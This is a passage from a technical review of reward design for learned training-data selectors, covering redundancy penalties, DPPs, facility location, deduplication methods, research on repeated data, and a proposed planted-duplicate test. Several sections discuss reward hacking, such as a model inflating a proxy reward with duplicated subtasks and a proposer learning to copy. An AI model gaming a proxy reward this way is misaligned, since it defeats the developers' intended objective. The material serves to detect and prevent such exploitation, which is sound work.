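| 90% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.4% |

RL-Selector came first at five of the seven budgets, with a large lead only at 20%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it also beat all the other methods when one network chose the images and a different one trained on them. This held for two training networks at three budgets, though in one case the lead was only 0.03 points. On ImageNet-1k, a large vision model trained on 90% of the images reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the full set. Yang and colleagues ran each ImageNet experiment only once, so a difference this small could be chance.

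The learned policy seems to help, since accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 0.4 to 1.6 points when the researchers replaced it with a fixed rule based on coverage. But the policy may not have learned what the formula rewards. Rewarding distance from other images in the same class should produce looser classes, yet the images the policy kept from CIFAR-10 formed tighter classes than the full dataset.

These datasets consist mostly of separate photographs, and the paper reports no test with duplicates added. A high summed distance here mainly identifies unusual images, and dropping typical images from a crowded class may be a sensible way to use less data. But unusual images can be mislabelled. A cat labelled "dog" earns a high reward because it is far from most dogs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work if noisy examples dominate the data.

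### Distance to the nearest chosen example

A better measure is the distance from a candidate to the nearest example already chosen. *MiniRec* (2026), which selects training data for recommendation models, uses this distance as its diversity score and recalculates it after every pick. In the ten-image example, once the program has picked one copy at position 10, the other copy's diversity score falls to 0, while each image at position 0 scores 10, so the next pick is an image at position 0. Distance alone would favour outliers, so *MiniRec* combines it with scores for how learnable and how representative an example is.

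Han, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *RADS*, build a nearest-neighbour penalty into a learned selector's reward. Their classifier learns to detect disease from one type of hospital report and must then adapt to another type. The selector goes through unlabelled reports of the new type and chooses a few for medical experts to label. It earns

$$r = u(x) - \frac{\lambda}{1+\delta(x,S)}$$

for choosing report $x$ when it has already chosen the set $S$. The utility $u(x)$ is the report's BALD score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied by a weight for the class that the classifier predicts. The distance from $x$ to the nearest chosen report is $\delta(x,S)$. The first pick has no penalty.

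The penalty weight $\lambda$ is only 0.01, so a perfect copy loses 0.01. A report that the classifier classifies as positive has a class weight of at least 0.9, so if its scaled BALD score is 0.5, its copy still earns at least 0.44. The penalty can therefore change which of two reports earns the higher immediate reward only if their utilities differ by less than 0.01.

The distance also has little to do with the text of a report. Han and colleagues compare the logarithms of the classifier's predicted probabilities, and with only two classes, both numbers depend on a single probability. Two reports about different organs count as identical if the classifier gives each a 70% chance of disease. But a reworded copy can count as different. If the rewording changes the prediction from 70% to 80%, $\delta$ is 0.43 and the penalty falls from 0.010 to 0.007.

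The selector's state has only five numbers: two log-probabilities, the entropy, the BALD score and the share of the budget already used. None of them measures whether a candidate resembles the selector's earlier choices. Suppose the selector has chosen one report and now reaches another. Its state is the same whether the two are identical or have nothing in common, so it must make the same decision in both cases. It can learn only the average penalty for reports in that state. Adding $\delta(x,S)$ to the state would be a simple improvement.

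Han and colleagues tested the parts of their method by choosing five reports on PET-CT scans, which the classifier then used to learn to detect invasive fungal infections. The test set has only 42 reports, of which 31 are positive. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Version | Correct | Infections found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34 | 27 | 4 | 0.871 |
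| Utility without the penalty | 33 | 29 | 7 | 0.866 |
| Greedy selection, same objective | 24 | 14 | 1 | 0.609 |

F1 combines the share of infections found with the share of alarms that were correct. The full method got one more report right than the version without the penalty but missed two more infections. Han and colleagues stress the importance of not missing positive cases, so the version without the penalty may be preferable. They also attribute the difference partly to the reinforcement learning sampler, so it is unclear whether the version without the penalty used the same sampler. A difference of one report out of 42 is too little evidence for either explanation.

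The greedy result is harder to explain. If the greedy version takes the report with the highest reward at each step, its total over five picks must be within 0.04 of the best possible total, because each of the four later picks loses at most 0.01. The learned policy can't have earned much more reward than the greedy version, yet its choices produced a far better classifier. Maximising this reward evidently didn't make the selection good. The class mix may matter more. When the researchers randomly chose sets of five reports with different class mixes, all-positive sets worked best, and the learned selector had also chosen only positive reports.

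### When more coverage does not help

A redundancy penalty can increase variety without improving the trained model. *DAiSy* (2026) compares four such penalties for choosing documents to train a language model. A count penalty, which applies one fixed rule to all documents, raised coverage of the documents to 80%. A penalty based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) raised it to 60%, but neither penalty improved performance on the target task.

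The other two penalties use gradients. A gradient penalty lowers a document's score if its gradient points in the same direction as those of other documents in its batch. A momentum penalty compares the document's gradient with the optimiser's running average of recent gradients, so it can detect repetition across several training steps. These penalties raised coverage by only 10%, but both improved performance on the target task and learning on general web text.

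This suggests that a penalty should measure overlap in what examples teach, even if the selected examples then vary less in content. Gradients come closer to measuring this overlap than embeddings do. But if the model still has much to learn from one kind of document, the gradients of useful new documents will point in roughly the same direction as those of recent ones, and the momentum penalty will lower the new documents' scores. *DAiSy* also standardises the utility and the penalty separately, because their scales differ and drift during training. RADS uses a small fixed weight without this adjustment.

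### Scoring the whole set

A set-level score can account for overlap without a separate penalty. One option is a determinantal point process (DPP), which gives each possible set a probability proportional to the determinant of a table of similarities. Each entry in the table is $q_i q_j s_{ij}$, where $q_i$ is the quality of example $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of $i$ and $j$. For two examples, the determinant is

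$$q_1^2 q_2^2\,(1-s_{12}^2).$$

If the examples are identical, $s_{12}=1$ and the score is zero. Two near-copies that each have a quality of 0.9 and have a similarity of 0.99 score 0.013. A pair with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.28, about 21 times as much.

The logarithm of this determinant has diminishing returns, like the information formula for the thermometers. The thermometer formula adds 1 to each diagonal entry before taking the determinant, so a second reading of the same room keeps some value. A plain DPP doesn't add the 1, so it never chooses an exact copy of an item already in the set, even when a repeated measurement would be useful.

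A near-copy with a similarity of 0.99 still scores higher than an unrelated example if its quality is more than about seven times as high. Raw losses used as quality scores could easily differ by that much. The number of features also limits how large a set the score can assess. If the program computes similarity as the inner product of 512 features, every set of more than 512 examples has a determinant of zero, so the score can't distinguish good sets of that size from bad ones.

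Han and colleagues tested an existing DPP method that combines uncertainty with diversity. With five reports, it reached an F1 of 0.609, compared with an average of 0.639 for random selection. In another test, with two reports, its published results all matched those of selection by uncertainty alone, so it probably chose the same two reports. These sets are too small to support general conclusions about DPPs, but they show that a diversity term doesn't guarantee a different selection.

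Facility location takes another approach and measures how well the chosen set $S$ represents the pool $P$:

$$F(S)=\sum_{i\in P}\max_{j\in S}s_{ij}.$$

Each pool item adds its similarity to the closest chosen example to the score. In the ten-image example, suppose the similarity is 1 for images at the same location and 0 otherwise. Choosing one image at location 0 scores 8. Adding a second image from there leaves the score at 8, while adding one of the copies at location 10 raises it to the maximum of 10. The pair that RL-Selector's formula prefers would score only 2.

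But facility location gives credit for representing every copy in the pool, so it can favour large groups of near-duplicates. Suppose the foggy scene's 200 frames split into two equal groups, with a similarity of 0.97 within each group and 0.90 between them. After the selector takes one frame, a frame from the other group adds 0.07 for each of the 99 other frames in its group and 0.10 for itself, a total of 7.03. An isolated image with a similarity of 0.3 to its nearest chosen example adds only 0.7, so the selector takes a second foggy frame before any isolated image. Removing near-duplicates first, or giving each scene the same total weight, would prevent this.

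Both scores can require a lot of memory and computation. For a pool of a million examples, a full table of similarities has a trillion entries and takes about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Drawing an exact sample from a general DPP usually starts with a decomposition whose running time grows with the cube of the pool size. Greedy selection is faster, and with efficient updates it takes about $nk^2$ steps to choose $k$ examples from a pool of $n$ for a DPP, once the similarities are available. A simple greedy method for facility location takes about $n^2k$ steps, although storing only each item's nearest neighbours reduces this considerably. For facility location with non-negative similarities, greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

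A learned selector can use the change in either kind of score after each pick as its reward. These rewards telescope, so the reward for picking a copy is only what the copy adds to the score. The selector's state must also describe the chosen set. Otherwise, as in RADS, the reward will depend on similarities that the state does not capture.

### Picking at random

Another remedy leaves the per-item scores alone and changes how the program uses them. In their 2021 paper on stochastic batch acquisition, Kirsch and colleagues replace top-*k* selection with random sampling that favours high scores. In one version, the probability of choosing example $i$ is proportional to

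$$s_i^{\beta},$$

where $s_i$ is its score. If $\beta$ is zero, every example has the same chance. As $\beta$ increases, the method approaches top-*k* selection. The program doesn't need to draw the examples one at a time. It can add suitable random noise to the logarithms of the scores and take the *k* highest results, which is equivalent to sampling without replacement.

On Repeated MNIST, with four copies of each digit and ten images chosen per round, sampling from BALD scores clearly beat taking the top ten. Sampling came close to BatchBALD, which scores a batch jointly, with $\beta=1$ and did better than it with $\beta=8$. However, $\beta=8$ was a tuned value, so the comparison somewhat favours sampling.

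Random picking is also far cheaper than joint scoring. This table shows the time needed to choose a batch from a pool of 10,000 images, without the time for training:

| Batch size | Top-*k* | Random picking | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 9.4 minutes |
| 100 | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| 500 | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 8.3 hours |

The method doesn't compare images with one another, so its success depends on how the copies are distributed. In Repeated MNIST, each original image has only a few copies. Suppose 1,000 different originals score equally well and each has four copies. If the program draws ten of these 4,000 images at random, the chance that at least two are copies of the same original is only about 3%.

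Random picking is much less effective against a single large group. In the driving example, 200 foggy frames each score 0.9 and 200 frames from different scenes each score 0.6. With a budget of 200, top-*k* selection takes only foggy frames. Random picking with $\beta=1$ takes about 114 foggy frames, compared with an expected 100 if it ignored the scores. With $\beta=8$, the value that worked best on Repeated MNIST, it takes about 182.

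A learned selector could also undo the randomness by widening the gaps between its scores, which makes the examples it scores highest more likely to be picked. If its reward adds up per-item scores, it earns more by doing this. Squaring every score, for example, has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Setting a minimum probability for every candidate, as Actor-Curator does, limits this effect.

Randomness can also reduce the damage from a misleading score. Kirsch and colleagues tested entropy-based selection on images of characters, some hidden behind other shapes. Selecting the highest-scoring images favoured hidden characters that no model could identify. Adding randomness to the selection largely corrected this, although the clustering-based method BADGE still did better. Data Agent's reward includes entropy, so randomness might also help it with ambiguous images.

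### Bonuses for novelty

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching states it hasn't seen before. Jha and colleagues tried one called random network distillation in their selector for language-model data. A fixed network with random parameters turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The agent's bonus is the prediction error, which is high for unfamiliar states and falls with repeated visits.

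The selector's state is the set of text clusters already chosen, so the bonus rewards unfamiliar combinations of clusters, even if their texts are similar. With 64 clusters and three picks, there are 41,664 possible sets, and a set of three nearly identical clusters counts as new the first time it is chosen, just like any other set.

The selector's state representation could even increase the bonus for redundancy. The standard DQN setup describes a set by the mean and variance of its clusters' embeddings. Three nearly identical clusters have a low variance that few other sets share, so the prediction network might take longer to learn such a set.

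Adding the bonus to DQN had these effects on the accuracy of the final model:

| Dataset | DQN | DQN with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 57.6% | 35.3% |
| GooglePlay | 65.6% | 63.8% |
| MetaHate | 69.4% | 70.9% |
| MMLU | 44.3% | 44.2% |

On ANLI, which has three possible labels, the result is barely above guessing and far below the 54.2% for random selection. The bonus may have led the selector to choose unusual sets that taught the model little, or the training run may have been unlucky.

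With PPO, the bonus may have made little difference. MetaHate accuracy was 59.5% with the bonus and 60.9% with ordinary PPO. One of the paper's tables shows a larger drop, from 88.0% to 59.5%, but the higher figure comes from a version with a warm start. Jha and colleagues conclude that the bonus offers no meaningful benefit for this task.

The bonus was mainly meant to help the selector explore, so these results provide little evidence about rewards for dissimilar examples. A diversity reward would have to compare the texts themselves, as CompassPlay's novelty factor does for theorems.

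### Removing duplicates before selection

If an engineer removes duplicates from the pool first, the selector can't earn reward from them. Hashes handle exact copies. For texts with small edits, a common method is MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of words two documents share:

1. The program splits each document into overlapping runs of, for example, five words.
2. It applies a hash function to every run and keeps the smallest result. Two documents get the same smallest result with a probability equal to their overlap $J$, the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number that appear in either.
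3. It repeats this with 100 hash functions and divides the results into 20 groups of five.
4. It compares two documents in detail only if all five results match in at least one group.

The probability that a pair reaches the detailed comparison is

$$1-(1-J^5)^{20}.$$

The chance that the program compares two documents is over 99.9% for an overlap of 0.8, 47% for an overlap of 0.5 and about 5% for an overlap of 0.3. The program can therefore find close matches without comparing every pair. The engineer then sets a threshold, such as 0.8, above which the program discards one of the two documents.

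Overlap falls quickly as edits accumulate. A 100-word text has 96 five-word runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them and leaves an overlap of 0.90. Changing ten well-spaced words lowers the overlap to 0.32, even if each replacement is a synonym. The pair has a 6% chance of reaching the detailed comparison and would fall below the threshold if it did.

Embedding-based methods can catch reworded duplicates. SemDeDup, for instance, sorts examples into clusters and compares embeddings only within each cluster. With a million examples in 1,000 equal clusters, this reduces comparisons from about 500 billion to 500 million. However, SemDeDup misses similar pairs that fall into different clusters, and the engineer still has to choose a similarity threshold within clusters.

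The right similarity threshold depends on the task. Two driving frames may have almost identical embeddings even though a distant traffic light is red in one and green in the other. A low threshold would discard one of these frames and deprive the model of a valuable contrast, while a high threshold would keep both but also let through more redundant frames.

Video is also difficult because it changes gradually. Suppose a camera records 19 frames, and the embedding turns by 5 degrees from each frame to the next, for a total of 90 degrees. The cosine similarity of neighbouring frames is 0.996, while that of the first and last is 0. With a threshold of 0.95, a program that links every pair above the threshold joins all 19 frames into one group and may keep only one. A program that compares each frame only with those it has already kept would keep five.

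Filtering greatly reduces the possible damage even when some near-duplicates remain. If it cuts the foggy scene from 200 frames to ten, a top-*k* selector can fill at most ten of its 200 places with that scene. However, the selector still earns full reward for each remaining frame and for repeats that the filter cannot detect, such as examples that look different but teach the model the same thing. A proposer has no stored pool to filter, so the program must check each task as the proposer writes it.

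### Repeats that carry no cost

Removing duplicates at the wrong stage can prevent the reward from reflecting repetition. The clearest example comes from a related setting, choosing software tools instead of training data. In *MagicSelector* (2026), the Agentic Search Team at HONOR trained a language model to split a phone user's request into subtasks. A search program finds tools for each subtask, and the system merges the results into one list. The model earns a reward if this list ranks the right tools higher than a search using the original request does, and a further reward for finding all the tools needed.

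The system removes duplicate tools, then gives one reward for the whole set. If the model writes the same subtask twice and the search returns the same tools, the score doesn't change. A reworded repeat may even help by finding a tool that the first version missed. In a data selector with a fixed budget, however, a repeat takes the place of another example.

The full reward also includes a preference score from another model, which rates the subtasks for accuracy, completeness and clarity. When the researchers removed this score, the duplication rate rose to 5.24%. Ranking quality stayed high on familiar types of tools, at 90.6 out of 100, but fell to 78.6 on unfamiliar ones. *MagicSelector* describes this as reward hacking. The duplicates were probably repeated subtasks, since the system had already removed repeated tools. But the preference score covers much more than repetition, so the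 drop on unfamiliar tools may have had other causes.

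## What repeated data does to a model, and how to test a selector for exploiting it

Penalties and filters against redundancy are based on the assumption that a repeated example is worth less than a new one. Experiments mostly support this, but the harm from repetition ranges from negligible to severe, and repetition sometimes helps.

### Repeating a small part of the data

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained language models on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text the model saw once, and 10% from a small subset it saw many times. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the subset, so a smaller subset meant more repeats. A model with 800 million parameters that saw 0.1% of the data 100 times did about as well as a model half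 its size.

Repeating a large subset a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny subset a huge number of times. The damage peaked in between, around where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a model in this range can memorise the subset, but that doing so uses much of its capacity. The models' ability to copy text from earlier in a passage suffered most. With 3% repeated data, some models copied as badly as models a third of their size, though their overall loss was close to normal.

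*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) returned to this design with training lengths matched to model size, and measured the damage in compute. At the worst repeat count, a model with 344 million parameters only reached the loss that a run without repeats would reach with 67% of the compute. If the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, about 10% of the compute would have been wasted, so the repeats must have made the model worse.

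The loss rose by only 1.0% to 4.2% at the worst repeat count in each series of runs. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even these small rises correspond to a lot of compute. The 67% is a rough figure because the conversion from loss to compute relies on a curve fitted to only six runs.

Larger models reach their worst point after fewer repeats. Chudnovsky and colleagues estimate that this point comes at about 1,400 repeats for a model with 34 million parameters and 155 for one with 344 million. Kazdan and colleagues saw a related pattern when they drew training documents, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small models trained almost normally on small pools, while larger ones fell further and further behind.

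Their theory offers a reason. Suppose a model trains on $n$ texts that express $K$ equally common meanings, and $\rho$ measures how similar its updates are for two texts with the same meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The texts are then worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent ones. With 10,000 texts and 1,000 meanings, that is about 5,000 for a weak model with $\rho = 0.1$ and 1,000 for a strong one with $\rho = 0.9$.

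All these training runs used exact copies, which Kazdan and colleagues call a worst case. Near-duplicates may do less damage.

### Repeating the whole dataset

Repetition harms a model much less when it is spread evenly across the data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, repeating all the available text each time. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once.

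They summarised their results with a formula for effective data. If a model sees $U$ different tokens and then repeats them $R$ times, the training is worth

$$U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

fresh tokens, where $R^{*}$ is about 15. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh data, but a hundred are worth only 16.

The formula gives a rough idea of what the selector in the foggy-night example loses. Suppose the scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are what each frame is worth alone, and the 200 foggy frames are exact repeats. Together they are worth 14.4, compared with 120 for the varied set and 180 according to the reward. The best choice is seven foggy frames and 193 others, worth about 121. (The formula describes whole text collections, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

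Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* by working out, for each run with repeated data, how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when the training budget was up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it was 300.

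About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single epoch on the same text ended with a higher loss. The 2023 formula cannot describe this, because effective data in that formula never falls as repeats increase. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses a different formula, which counts repeats as useful data but adds an overfitting penalty. The penalty rises faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply for large models and small datasets.

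Chai and Xiong kept the numbers of different and repeated tokens the same but concentrated the repeats on fewer texts, which raised the loss by 0.004 bits per byte, a small but measurable amount. When they changed only the order of the data, repeating each block of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats out. A selector that takes a whole group of near-duplicates in one round both concentrates the repeats and places them close together. Their models had at most 2 billion parameters and trained without weight decay, a technique that limits the size of parameters and makes repetition less harmful.

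### Copies in image data

Vision experiments give a less consistent picture. Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, added copies of randomly chosen images to CIFAR-10:

| Added copies | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 41.2% |
| 30% | 74.1% | 27.4% |
| 60% | 75.1% | 20.9% |

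Adversarial training shows the model slightly altered images that are designed to fool it. The figures are accuracy on unaltered test images.

The gain under ordinary training probably doesn't mean that copies are as good as new images. The copies were added to the training set, so the model trained on more images per epoch. A model that has not finished learning may benefit from any extra training, and 70.7% is far below the 96.1% that a full CIFAR-10 run reached in the RL-Selector experiments. Under a fixed budget, each copy would replace another image.

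Copies can also unbalance the classes. In a simple two-class problem, Aghabagherloo and colleagues drew 70% of the copies from one class. With copies equal to 40% of the dataset, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on that class but fell from 85% to 61% on the other, and overall accuracy fell from 76% to 72%.

Removing overlap from driving data can be harmless. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) looked at objects that appear in two cameras at once. For several pairs of cameras, it found that detectors trained with fewer of these repeated views did as well as detectors trained on all the data, or slightly better.

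### When repetition helps

Repeating good data can improve a model more than adding poor data. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared a large web dataset with the tenth of it that a quality classifier ranked highest. Ten epochs on that tenth gave higher benchmark scores than one epoch on the whole dataset, but only with increased weight decay. Repeated data was still worse than fresh data of equal quality. The largest model scored 0.523 after ten epochs on repeated data and 0.550 after one epoch on the same amount of fresh data.

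The number of copies can itself be a sign of quality, perhaps because people repost useful pages. Fang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, which they chose from the filtered dataset in four ways:

| How they chose the documents | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates, then sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
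| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document with at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Random sampling did better than removing duplicates first, because documents with many copies tended to be good and were more likely to be picked at least once. Keeping whole groups of copies did worst by far, because training on every copy was harmful. A selector does the same thing if it takes every member of a high-scoring cluster.

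Developers of large datasets have reached similar compromises. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that when duplicates were removed across many snapshots of the web, the text left over was worse than the text removed. *K2-V2* (2025) trains on a document three times if it had two to five copies and ten times if it had more than 1,000, so the most copied documents get only about three times the weight of those with two copies. *FineWeb2* (2025) also repeats documents according to their number of copies, after checking how many documents with that number pass its quality filters, and reports a strong improvement. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that keeping a varying number of copies of repeated passages led to an average of 52.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.1 for keeping one copy of each.

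The strongest evidence that repetition can help comes from fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compares language models taught to reason from worked solutions, using equal numbers of training steps. With 51,200 steps, one model averaged 17% on three benchmarks after a single pass over 51,200 solutions, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 of them. Both sets came from the same source, so lower quality in the larger set cannot explain the difference.

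Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers within the length limit, since unfinished answers earn no marks. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Too much repetition hurt the smallest model, whose score peaked at 29% after eight epochs and fell to 12% after 128.

Repeating examples can even help when they are chosen at random. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) trained models on mathematical problems with a fixed number of training examples. One model was trained on 25 million examples shown 18 times each, mixed with 150 million shown once, and reached 92% accuracy. Choosing the repeated examples more carefully brought no further improvement, so a selector could earn no credit for such a gain.

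Copies can also average out label errors, but only if each copy is labeled independently. Suppose annotators are wrong 20% of the time and err independently. A majority vote of five labels is wrong 5.8% of the time. If all five copies share one annotator's label, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the model trains on each mistake five times.

### Telling a failure from a sensible choice

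A budget turns the choice into a comparison between a repeat and whatever else could fill its place. Let $S$ be the rest of the selection, $x'$ a near-duplicate of something in $S$, and $y$ another available example. Choosing $x'$ is a mistake if

$$V(S\cup\{x'\}) < V(S\cup\{y\}).$$

The selector is exploiting its reward if it makes this choice because the reward scores $x'$ as though nothing like it were in $S$.

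A second exposure to a good document usually passes this test if the alternative is spam, and so does a repeated measurement with independent errors. The two-hundredth frame of a foggy scene almost certainly fails if frames from other useful scenes are available. If the pool has nothing else useful, choosing that frame could be sensible, although stopping early might be better.

An engineer cannot conclude that a selector has failed from the number of near-duplicates alone. They also have to train models and check whether a different selection would have worked better.

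### Planting copies in the pool

Engineers can create a pool in which they know exactly which examples are redundant. Several researchers have tested fixed selection rules on such pools, as in the Repeated MNIST experiments. *HEAL* (2024) stored every example five times and found that many methods for choosing examples to label did worse than random choice. In *A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning* (2022), a rule that picks images by entropy was very sensitive to the number of copies, because it chose copies of the most informative images in the same round.

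Small numbers of copies may have no visible effect, so a test should include several levels of duplication. *TSDS* (2024) varied both the share of texts that had copies and the number of copies of each. Selection methods worked about as well as before when the copies made up less than 10% of the pool. When 1% of the texts had 1,000 copies each, which made the pool eleven times as large, all but one of the methods lost more than 2 points on average.

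To test a learned selector, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside the held-out data before making any copies, so that no copy of a test example gets into the pool.
2. Choose 1% of the pool at random and add 100 noisy copies of each item, with the original's label.
3. Train the selector on this pool, and train an identical selector on the pool without copies.
4. At regular intervals, freeze each selector, let it choose a set, and train a fresh model on that set.

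The random choice in step 2 matters because natural copies can be a sign of quality, and choosing items at random makes copying unrelated to quality. For images, the noise can be a small random change to each pixel. For text, *SCARV* (2026) drops, swaps, repeats and replaces words and shuffles longer segments. Too much noise would ruin the text or turn the copies into new examples, so the engineer should check that adding copies of an item improves a model much less than adding different items does.

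The selector's choice then needs three comparison sets of the same size:

| Training set | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | Whether the selector is useful at all |
| Random choice after removing the planted copies | How much simple deduplication would achieve |
| The selector's choice, with surplus copies replaced by random items | What the copies cost |

A surplus copy is any member of a planted group beyond the first one chosen. Replacements for surplus copies should come from groups not yet represented in the set.

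Random choice from the pool is an easy baseline to beat. If the original pool has 10,000 items, the copies double it to 20,000, and the budget is 1,000, a random selection will contain about 406 surplus copies. A selector could beat this baseline and still waste hundreds of its picks on copies, so the deduplicated baseline is needed.

The last comparison, which replaces surplus copies with random items, is the most informative. If the replacement clearly improves the trained model, the selector was choosing repeats over more useful data. If it makes no difference, the copies were harmless at this budget. If it makes the model worse, either the repeats were useful or the random items were bad.

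The engineer should also plot the proxy reward and held-out performance against the number of selector updates. Exploitation would be clearest if the reward kept rising and the number of surplus copies grew while held-out performance leveled off or fell. The selector trained without copies is the control. If its reward and performance diverge in the same way, something other than the planted copies is probably responsible.

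The models need full training runs because checkpoints taken partway through can put different amounts of repetition in the wrong order, as Chai and Xiong warn. They also found that the gap between loss on familiar and unfamiliar text can mislead. When they repeated blocks of text in a row, the gap almost disappeared while held-out loss got worse. Testing only a small model is also risky, since repeat counts that do little harm to a small model can hurt larger ones.

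All this takes a lot of compute, but it is feasible for small models. With ten checkpoints and three random seeds, training on the selector's choices and on the versions with replacements takes 60 runs. The two random baselines add six runs, and the control selector adds 30.

### The effective number of clusters

Counting the clusters that appear in a selection can hide a heavy concentration in one of them. A better measure uses entropy. If a share $p_c$ of the picks falls in cluster $c$, the effective number of clusters is

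$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Bigr).$$

If the picks are spread evenly over $k$ clusters, the result is $k$. If they all fall in one cluster, it is 1.

Suppose a selector makes 100 picks, 50 from one cluster and one from each of 50 others. The large cluster contributes $0.5\ln 2 = 0.347$ to the entropy, and the 50 single picks contribute $50 \times 0.01\ln 100 = 2.303$. The total is 2.649, so the effective number of clusters is $e^{2.649} = 14.1$, although the picks come from 51 clusters.

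Kazdan and colleagues use a related count, $1/\sum_c p_c^2$, which is the inverse of the chance that two random draws come from the same cluster. It gives large clusters more weight and is only 3.9 in this example. Some researchers instead report normalised entropy, as *NADS* (2026) does when comparing the variety of data chosen by different methods. The usual version divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of clusters. The result here is 0.67, which could be read as fairly diverse even though half the picks are in one cluster.

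In the planted-copy test, each planted group is one cluster and every other item is its own cluster. A random selection of 1,000 items from the pool of 20,000 has an effective number of about 420, and a selection without surplus copies has 1,000. A trained selector that scores far below 420 favours copies more than random selection does. The test should also measure an untrained selector, which may favour some groups before it has learned anything from the reward.

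With natural data, the result depends on how the program forms the clusters. Very broad clusters would group together examples that differ in useful ways, while very narrow ones would separate near-duplicates. The measure also doesn't account for quality, so a selection of 1,000 unrelated spam messages would get a perfect score.

### The missing experiment

Searches of arXiv found no study that trained a selector by reinforcement learning on a fixed pool full of duplicates and measured whether it learned to exploit them. Yang et al. and Jha et al. trained such selectors but reported no tests with planted copies. Yoon et al. planted wrong labels instead. The CompassPlay proposer learned to copy, but it wrote its own tasks rather than selecting them from a fixed pool.

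The closest match is *DAiSy*, whose selector learns by regression. After each training step, *DAiSy* scores each document separately by how well its gradient matches that of a target dataset. A linear model learns to predict the documents' ranks from their embeddings and then chooses the next documents.

When the pool was small, this selector repeatedly chose the same documents. The count and embedding penalties described earlier lowered the loss on general web text but raised it on the target tasks. For those tasks, the repeated documents were apparently more useful than the ones that replaced them.

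## Which data sources are most exposed

How much a selector can earn from near-duplicates depends largely on the pool. A source of data is most exposed if it meets five conditions:

1. It contains many near-duplicates.
2. The copies score highly on the reward in use.
3. Their scores stay high after the model has learned one of them.
4. The similarity measure behind the filter or penalty misses them.
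5. Outsiders can add more.

A selector can exploit a source only if the source contains copies that score well. The damage is larger if those scores stay high, because the selector can return to the same copies every round. If outsiders can add copies, the problem is also harder to stop, since a pool that was clean when the engineer checked it may not stay clean.

How high a source scores, and for how long, depends as much on the reward as on the source. Unlike a loss reward, a fixed quality score, such as a classifier's rating of each document, doesn't fall during training, because it doesn't depend on the model being trained. CompassPlay's alignment reward, which ignores gradient length, can stay near 1 even when the model has little left to learn from a text.

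Published duplication rates measure different things. If every document in a pool appears exactly twice, 100% of documents have a duplicate, but deduplication removes only 50%.

### Crawled web text

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the cleaning of 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for training language models. After basic filtering, 38.7 billion documents remained. Hashing flagged 67% of them as exact copies, and MinHash, with a direct check of similar pairs, flagged 23% of the rest. A last step that cut repeated passages removed a few more, for a total reduction of 75%. MinHash removed only 2.3% of academic PDFs. This should be compared with the 23% for web documents, because the PDF collection started out with unique files.

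Much of the exact duplication comes from repeatedly saving the same unchanged page. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic websites, hashing across all crawls reduced 786 million texts to 111 million, a cut of 86%. But if a page changed slightly between crawls, its old versions stay in the pool.

Duplication rates vary a lot between pipelines and sources. *K2-V2* reports that only 17% of documents were exact copies across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and some curated data, probably because its earlier cleaning steps differed. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), one MinHash recipe removed 22.4% of an Armenian web corpus but 0.9% of a Russian one from the same crawler.

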